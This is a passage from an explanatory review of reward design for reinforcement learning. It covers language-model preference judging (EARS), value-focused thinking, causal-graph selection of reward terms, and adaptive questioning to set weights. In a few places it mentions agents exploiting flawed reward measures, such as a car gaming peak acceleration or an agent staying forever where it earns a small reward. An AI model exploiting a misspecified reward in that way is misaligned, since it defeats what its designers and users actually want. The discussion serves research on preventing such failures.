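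If the labeller makes no random errors, linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the answers, as in the algorithms of Abel and colleagues. Otherwise, the method fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry model. Either way, the result is an ordinary reward function that adds up weighted terms at every step, and no agent has yet acted in the environment.

Many imagined trajectories could never happen, such as a pandemic with no restrictions, no vaccine and no cases. Comparing them can still reveal a trade-off, because the same weights apply to possible and impossible outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can make sense of such comparisons.

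### Results with simulated answers

The researchers first had a program answer the comparisons using the target reward function, so that the results would not depend on how well a language model understood the description. With 2,000 answers that included random errors, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two glucose targets. On the average-speed target it scored 0.90, slightly less than a language model scored when it wrote the function from either description.

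These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The target functions score real steps, but the program had to judge lists of totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute judge to match the target's ranking of 500 real trajectories as closely as possible. They then used the same 500 trajectories to score the result.

The choice of terms greatly affected the scores. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw observations as terms, the glucose scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07, and both pandemic scores fell below zero. The agent in the pandemic task observes 312 numbers, many of them irrelevant to any objective, and the search for informative pairs kept producing questions about the irrelevant ones.

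EARS also needed far fewer answers than a standard method that learned from real trajectories, but that method had to use a small neural network to learn from every observation at every step, which in the glucose task is more than half a million numbers per trajectory. A second method, which received only the total of each observation, is a better comparison. EARS usually matched or beat it without using any real trajectories.

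### A better judge than writer

In the main test, the language model read the description and compared the pairs itself. With the realistic description, the score on the first glucose target, lowest health risk, rose from 0.27 when the model wrote the reward function to 0.85 when it judged pairs. If there are no ties, these scores mean agreement on about 64% and 93% of pairs. Scores also rose from 0.79 to 0.89 on the cost target, and from 0.68 to 0.74 on the pandemic target without political cost.

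Each figure comes from only three runs, and the 0.27 is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.29. The detailed description gives firmer evidence for the same target because the standard errors are smaller. The written functions averaged 0.21 with a standard error of 0.17, and EARS averaged 0.84 with a standard error of less than 0.01. Both methods used the same model and text, so the text must have contained information that the model did not use when it wrote the function.

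One plausible reason is that a judge sees the totals for a whole trajectory, while someone who writes weights has to predict how often each reward will occur and how the rewards will add up. The experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study made mistakes in this prediction. A judge who compares a dead patient with a living one whose glucose was somewhat high doesn't need to know that the simulation has 5,760 steps, because the learning algorithm works out how large the penalty for death must be.

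EARS also uses many more answers. The model judges each pair three times and the majority decides, so 1,000 pairs require 3,000 queries. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But errors from misreading the description are not independent, and repeated queries will not remove them.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of judging from the effect of writing, because EARS also had the terms from its first stage. A fairer test, which the researchers did not run, would give those terms to the model and ask it to write the weights directly. If the resulting functions scored about as well, the discussion about terms would explain most of EARS's performance.

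Judging did not help everywhere. On the pandemic target with a political cost, EARS scored 0.32 with the detailed description and 0.73 when the program answered for the target. The terms allowed a much higher score, so the model's answers were probably the main problem.

On the traffic target with safe gaps and smooth driving, EARS scored lower than direct writing with the realistic description. This may be partly because the description and the target treat collisions differently. In the description, safety is "the absolute baseline" and an attempt with a collision should count for nothing. The target gives a reward of 0 only on the step when the collision happens, so the car keeps its reward from earlier steps. For example, a car that receives 0.8 per step and crashes after 250 steps has a return of 200, while a slower car that receives 0.5 per step for 300 steps without crashing has a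 return of 150. A judge who follows the description will rank the safe drive higher, as most stakeholders would, and lose points for disagreeing with the target.

The scores also measure only how well the learned functions rank trajectories. The researchers didn't train agents on these functions because that would have taken a lot of compute. The 500 test trajectories came from agents learning to maximise the target, so they may not include the behaviour that a slightly wrong function would encourage.

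### Whose preferences the model supplies

No person labelled any of the preferences in these experiments. A language model wrote a description of each target, and a language model then interpreted it. Two copies of a model may interpret "very low" the same way more often than a stakeholder and a model would, so results with human descriptions could be worse. They could also be better in some cases, since a person can answer questions about what they meant.

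When a task description doesn't specify a trade-off, a model that compares outcomes has to use its own. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) developed a way to expose such trade-offs in diabetes care by asking five commercial models to compare pairs of synthetic glucose records. A designer could run a similar check before letting a model label preferences, and show the stakeholder any trade-off the description didn't specify.

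There is some evidence that models' choices resemble people's. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, longevity, working conditions and other respects. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

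A model can achieve this result without any information about the individual. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life in a pair. A model that always gives the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time, because both prefer the first life 49% of the time and both prefer the second 9% of the time. A model can therefore be a good substitute for a typical stakeholder and still be wrong about every member of the minority, so it may not suit a reward function for one patient's insulin pump, which has to match that patient's preferences.

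A conversation can bring out more of what a person wants than a single description does. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people criticised examples of an agent's behaviour and reflected on their reasons in a conversation with a language model. A second model then used each person's whole conversation to evaluate new trajectories on their behalf. In studies with 30 participants, its evaluations were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar model without the reflective conversation. Some of the participants' preferences may have formed only during the conversation, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect, in which case their first descriptions could not have contained them.

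## Building a reward function from objectives, terms and weights: from value-focused thinking to 2026

Someone has to turn a stakeholder's wishes into reward terms and weights, however the designer learns those wishes. In August 2026, Shi and Knox proposed a formal process for this, for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. Its three steps are to find measurable outcomes, choose a set of reward terms, and set the weights. This produces a linear reward function, which is the sum of each term multiplied by its weight. The paper proves results about choosing terms and relies on known results for setting weights, but it reports no experiments. Most of the evidence on whether the steps work therefore comes from older research on similar ideas.

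### Asking why an objective matters

Building a reward function begins with asking what people value, a question from decision analysis, the study of how to make difficult choices systematically. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Ralph Keeney argued that values should come before alternatives, which are only means of achieving those values. People who develop air pollution standards, for example, usually concentrate on parts per million of each pollutant. According to *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs if they asked stakeholders what mattered to them.

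Keeney's method is to list many objectives and ask why each one is important. The answers separate the objectives that are means from those that are ends, which Keeney calls fundamental objectives. This distinction affects what an AI assistant should do. Marklund and colleagues describe a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If the person enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if the person eats them only to stay healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

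One can keep asking why an objective matters. In an example from *Value-Focused Thinking*, a regulator of carbon monoxide could aim to reduce emissions, concentrations in the air, people's exposure or harm to health. Each later aim is a reason for the one before it and allows a wider range of actions. Keeney advises stopping at objectives that the available options affect and that the decision-maker can largely control. Quality of life is too broad an objective for choosing dinner, because most of what affects it is unrelated to dinner.

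Separating means objectives from fundamental objectives also prevents double counting. *Asset Management*, in the petroleum industry magazine JPT, gives the example of a pipeline. Accidents matter because they kill people, damage the environment and interrupt the flow of oil, so a company that scores its plans on accidents as well as on deaths and damage counts the same harm twice.

Choosing a measure involves a value judgement too. If a safety programme counts deaths, saving a ten-year-old and saving an eighty-year-old are equally valuable. If it counts expected years of life lost, which Keeney puts at 66 and 6 respectively, saving the child is eleven times as valuable. Weights also need units. "Casualties matter five times as much as costs" has no definite meaning unless it specifies how much of one is traded for the other, as in "avoiding one casualty is worth five million dollars".

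### Choosing questions that narrow down the weights

Market researchers have long faced a similar problem with weights when estimating how much a buyer values each feature of a product. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) proposed adapting each question to the buyer's earlier answers. The method treats every possible set of weights as a point in space. When a buyer prefers one camera to another, the answer rules out all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The remaining points form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. The next question's boundary should pass through the middle of the polyhedron, so that either answer removes about half of it. The boundary should also cut across the polyhedron's longest direction, where the weights are least certain.

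Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a related method for learning reward weights from a person's comparisons of trajectories. The method constructs pairs of trajectories that obey a car's dynamics. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights and chooses the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from that distribution, an approach called volume removal. In simulated driving, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not construct new trajectories.

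Shi and Knox combine the two ideas, using Keeney's question to identify the objectives and carefully chosen comparisons to set the weights. Between these steps, they add a new method for deciding which quantities to include.

### From a car journey to measurable outcomes

In Shi and Knox's example of a car journey, the designer lists everything the passenger asks for, asks why each item matters until reaching the fundamental objectives, and finds a way to measure each objective.

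| What the passenger asks for | Fundamental objective | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, save fuel | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

(Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.)

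A car rewarded for avoiding traffic might take an empty road that adds half an hour to the trip. If it is rewarded for arriving sooner instead, it avoids traffic only when that saves time.

The same question could have helped participant P25, whose Hungry-Thirsty agent would drink forever. Drinking matters in that game only because it lets the agent eat, so a designer who asked why it mattered would have rewarded only the absence of hunger.

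This step depends on a complete list of objectives. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that even when people face real decisions with serious consequences for themselves, they often miss up to half of the objectives they later recognise as important. If the passenger forgets to mention car sickness, the later steps cannot add it, because they only choose and weigh items from the list. Keeney suggests prompting people with questions such as what makes a particular option very good or very bad, what is wrong with the present situation, and what other stakeholders would want. When several people are involved, each should make a list before hearing anyone else's.

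It is also hard to know when to stop asking why. A passenger may want a short trip because they have a train to catch at nine. Arriving at 8:50 is then no better than arriving at 8:55, but arriving at 9:01 is much worse. For this passenger, minimising time would be a means to catching the train, so a constant reward for each minute saved would be wrong.

Finally, the measures can be poor. A car that makes an emergency stop to spare a cyclist may have a higher peak acceleration than one that scrapes the cyclist at low speed. Shi and Knox recognise that an agent may exploit such a measure, and they recommend several measures for each objective, so that it can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the objective requires.

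### Choosing a cheap set of terms

The list of measurable outcomes may now be longer than the designer wants, because some are expensive to measure and some may be redundant. Shi and Knox have the designer draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each quantity to everything it directly affects. The designer also gives each quantity a cost and marks the outcomes that the reward function must account for.

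They say that a set of chosen terms covers a quantity if either of these conditions holds:

- The quantity is in the set.
- The quantity has at least one cause in the graph, and the set covers all its direct causes.

A quantity with no causes in the graph must therefore be in the set itself. The idea is that a reward function does not need to include an outcome if it already includes everything that determines that outcome.

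For example, suppose including hard braking takes 3 units of effort, route choice 2, trip duration 1 and passenger satisfaction 6. Route choice affects both duration and satisfaction, and hard braking affects satisfaction. The designer wants to cover duration and satisfaction.

| Chosen terms | Cost | Duration covered? | Satisfaction covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and satisfaction | 7 | Yes | Yes |
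| Route and satisfaction | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Braking and route | 5 | Yes, through route | Yes, through both |
| Braking and duration | 4 | Yes | No, because route is not covered |

Braking and route are the valid choice with the lowest total, 5. The reward function then measures neither of the outcomes the designer wanted to cover.

With many quantities, checking every combination would take too long. Shi and Knox avoid this by proving that a set of terms is valid exactly when it includes at least one quantity on every path from a quantity without causes to a required outcome. If the set includes nothing on a path, it does not cover the path's first quantity. The next quantity then has an uncovered cause, so it is uncovered too, and so on up to the required outcome.

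This turns the choice into a minimum-cut problem. The graph can be treated as a network of pipes, with water entering at the quantities that have no causes and leaving at the required outcomes. Each quantity is a pipe whose capacity equals its cost, and the arrows can carry any amount. A set of terms is valid if closing its pipes stops all the water. A theorem from 1956 shows that the lowest total capacity of such a set equals the largest possible flow. In the example, 5 units can reach the outcomes, 3 through braking and 2 through route, so no valid set can cost less than 5. Standard algorithms find a valid set with the lowest cost in polynomial time.

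The answer is reliable only if the designer supplies accurate costs and arrows. If an easy survey reduced the cost of measuring satisfaction to 3, duration and satisfaction would become the cheapest choice, at 4. Shi and Knox also offer a rougher method for designers who lack some of this information. The designer starts with a proposed set, such as all the required outcomes, and replaces expensive terms with cheaper causes if the set exceeds the budget. With a budget of 6, the designer could replace satisfaction with braking and route but keep duration, because duration costs less than its cause. The total would be 6 instead of 5 because the set would still include duration, which route already covers.

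### Rewarding causes instead of outcomes

This step fits poorly with the rest of the process. Shi and Knox warn that reward shaping tends to build in people's ideas of how to do a task, and Knox's slides list shaping as a source of misalignment. Keeney's question is meant to separate fundamental objectives from means, yet the easiest choice in the example replaces both outcomes with their causes. This can go badly wrong, as with the agent in an earlier section that stayed forever at a stepping stone because it earned a small reward there.

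Replacing an outcome with its causes leaves the return unchanged if the causes fully determine the outcome and the reward function combines them correctly. But coverage only requires that the graph include the direct causes, and provides no way to check whether the designer has listed them all.

Suppose the city route normally takes 20 minutes and the ring road takes 25, so the reward function ranks the city route higher. If roadworks add half an hour to the city route, a reward based only on the route still ranks it higher, while one based on duration would rank the ring road higher. The car also loses no reward by waiting ten minutes at a green light, because it is still on the preferred route. The rougher method kept duration as a term for an extra cost of 1, which would prevent both mistakes.

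Loops in the graph create another risk, because the algorithm needs a graph without them. Trip time and collisions, for example, can each affect the other. Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from whichever quantity the designer can measure first, which in their example is trip time. If the graph then shows no other cause of collisions, including trip time in the reward function also counts as covering collisions. A reward function with trip time as its only term would pass the test, although no weight on trip time can distinguish a safe trip from a crash that takes equally long.

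The selection step can also remove the multiple measures that designers are advised to use for each objective. Suppose a designer measures safety by both peak acceleration and repair costs, and the graph shows speed as the only cause of both. If speed costs less to include than the two measures together, the lowest-cost set keeps speed and drops them, so an agent has only one measure to exploit.

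Rewarding causes also makes the later comparisons harder to interpret. To choose between a different route and a hard stop, the passenger has to estimate how each would affect the journey. If the passenger wrongly believes that the ring road takes 40 minutes, the mistake will affect the weight on the route, even though the passenger actually cares about time. A passenger who compares durations and levels of comfort does not need to know what causes them.

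A designer can reduce these risks without changing the algorithm by assigning a higher cost to a cause that predicts its outcome unreliably, since Shi and Knox let costs reflect quality as well as the expense of measurement. In the example, adding more than 2 to the cost of route makes duration and satisfaction the lowest-cost choice. However, someone has to judge how unreliable each cause is, which may be hard for the non-experts the process is meant to help.

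### Halving the range of possible weights

The designer now has a set of terms and needs a weight for each. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the reward function ranks trajectories, so only the proportions between the weights matter. With two terms and no negative weights, the possible proportions correspond to directions between 0 and 90 degrees.

For the passenger from the previous section, who wants a quick and safe trip, the terms could be minutes saved and hard stops avoided. At 0 degrees only time counts, at 90 degrees only hard stops count, and at 45 degrees a hard stop is as bad as one extra minute. If this passenger actually considers a hard stop as bad as three extra minutes, the angle is 71.6 degrees. Each question offers a choice between one hard stop and some number of extra minutes, chosen to halve the remaining range.

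| Extra minutes offered instead of one hard stop | Passenger chooses | Remaining range (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Extra minutes | 45–90 |
| 2.41 | Extra minutes | 67.5–90 |
| 5.03 | Hard stop | 67.5–78.8 |
| 3.30 | Hard stop | 67.5–73.1 |
| 2.79 | Extra minutes | 70.3–73.1 |
| 3.03 | Hard stop | 70.3–71.7 |
| 2.91 | Extra minutes | 71.0–71.7 |

After seven answers, the range is about 0.7 degrees wide, and the designer knows that a hard stop is as bad as 2.91 to 3.03 extra minutes.

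With more terms, the possible weights fill a many-sided region instead of a range of angles, and each answer cuts off part of it along a flat boundary. Shi and Knox use cutting-plane methods from optimisation to find a central point for the next cut to pass through. One option is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its distances to the boundaries. Another is the volumetric centre, which takes account of the region's volume and is preferable when answers are very hard to obtain.

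For n terms, the number of questions is at most proportional to n log κ, where

κ = nR/ε

Here R is the initial size of the region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log κ is about five times as large for eight terms as for two. With eight terms, reducing ε to 0.001 raises n log κ by only about a third. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the number of questions grows but not how many a particular passenger would have to answer.

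This efficiency is the strongest part of the proposal and a reason to keep the list of terms short. The passenger only has to choose between totals for whole journeys and never has to state a weight.

### One wrong answer

The halving method relies on every answer being correct. Suppose the passenger misreads the first question and chooses the hard stop over one extra minute. The method discards everything above 45 degrees, including the true value. If the passenger answers the other six questions correctly, the range ends between 44.3 and 45 degrees, so the designer concludes that a hard stop is about as bad as one extra minute. The resulting reward function ranks two hard stops above five extra minutes, a trade this passenger would refuse.

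*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) identifies this as a weakness of the 2004 market research method. That method was more accurate than other ways of choosing questions when people made few errors, but not when they made many. Early errors do the most damage because they discard the largest regions. If each of seven answers has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 30% chance that at least one is.

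Answers never conflict in Shi and Knox's method because each new question divides only the weights that are still possible, so either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the method cannot reveal a mistake through a contradiction. Repeating a few questions would take more time but could expose mistakes.

The 2007 paper solves the problem by using probabilities. If answers are right 90% of the time, the half that an answer contradicts keeps a 10% probability instead of disappearing, and later answers can raise it again. Simulations suggested that this helped where the older method had been weak, and a field experiment with more than 2,200 wine consumers in three countries gave promising results. The same change would make Shi and Knox's process more robust, though the designer would get a distribution over weights instead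 of one definite region. (An earlier section describes other models of noisy human answers.)

### Questions that people can answer

Halving the range can also produce questions that are hard to answer. In the sixth question in the table, someone who considers a hard stop exactly as bad as three extra minutes has to choose between a hard stop and 3.03 extra minutes. The difference is less than two seconds, so the answer is nearly random.

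In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case, in which a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. If the preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the question that splits the range evenly might compare 4.9 with 5.1, which a person may be unable to tell apart. They also prove that the volume removal measure gives its highest possible score to a question comparing two identical trajectories, because each answer is equally likely, even though the answer reveals nothing.

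Their alternative is to choose the question with the greatest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If two trajectories are identical, the robot can't predict the answer, but the person also has no basis for choosing, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the possible weights clearly favour one trajectory and the other half clearly favour the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1.

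In a user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had chosen them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in both simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. With simulated users, the information-gain method reduced wrong answers, especially to early questions, where mistakes would most harm a halving method. Bıyık and colleagues also allow an "about equal" answer and derive a rule for stopping when the information expected from the next question no longer justifies asking it.

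Shi and Knox could use some of these ideas. Unlike Bıyık and colleagues, they invent the trajectories as lists of totals, so they can choose any combination of minutes and hard stops, round the numbers, or move them closer to those of familiar trips. Sadigh and colleagues had to find trajectories that the car could drive.

This freedom may produce impossible trips, such as crossing a large city in two minutes without braking. EARS, from the previous section, has the same problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such outcomes sensibly.

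### What a weighted sum leaves out

Even correct answers about real trips can't produce a good reward function if no weighted sum of the chosen terms matches the passenger's preferences. Suppose a passenger would accept one hard stop to save three minutes, but not a second to save three more. No single penalty per hard stop fits both choices, because it would have to equal less than three minutes for the first and more than three minutes for the second.

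Shi and Knox put such effects into the terms. For example, a designer could add a separate term for every hard stop after the first. This works if the designer already knows the shape of the passenger's preferences, but asking about an existing term's weight will not reveal that another term is missing. A missing term is more likely when the designer uses terms for the causes of an outcome instead of the outcome itself. Passenger satisfaction may work well as a linear term even if its relationship to hard braking is nonlinear.

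*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) avoids assuming a linear reward by learning a probability distribution over whole reward functions instead of over a few weights. Its simulations and user study suggested that a robot could still learn efficiently from people's comparisons. But Shi and Knox's geometry and their bound on the number of questions apply only to linear rewards, whose weights are also easier for a stakeholder to inspect.

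Peak jerk, one of the measures in the car example, raises a different problem because a peak is not a sum over steps. The weighted sum in Shi and Knox's process scores a whole trajectory, but an agent usually receives a reward at each step. Suppose a trip has two stretches, each either gentle or rough. If only the peak matters, a trip that is rough and then gentle ties with one that is rough throughout. These trips differ only in the second stretch, so gentle and rough driving there must earn the same reward. But a trip that is gentle throughout must rank above one that is gentle and then rough, so gentle driving in the second stretch must earn more.

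No Markov reward can satisfy both conditions unless the state records the highest jerk so far. With that record, the reward function can penalise each increase in the peak, which reproduces the measure exactly. But the measure may be a poor one, because after one violent jolt, further jolts of the same size add no penalty, although most passengers would still mind them.

Keeney's book provides a more general test of whether a weighted sum is suitable. Compare two gambles, each decided by a coin toss:

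- The trip is either fast and smooth or slow and rough.
- The trip is either fast and rough or slow and smooth.

Both gambles give an even chance of a fast trip and an even chance of a smooth one, so any weighted sum of speed and smoothness gives them the same expected return. A passenger who can tolerate one fault but not both will prefer the gamble that never produces a slow, rough trip, and no weights can represent that preference.

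According to *Value-Focused Thinking*, a failure of this kind usually means that someone has overlooked a fundamental objective or treated a means as one. For example, the passenger may really care about arriving fit to give a talk, and could do so after a journey with one fault but not after a journey with both. The designer should then go back to the list of objectives and ask why speed and smoothness matter, rather than ask more about their weights.
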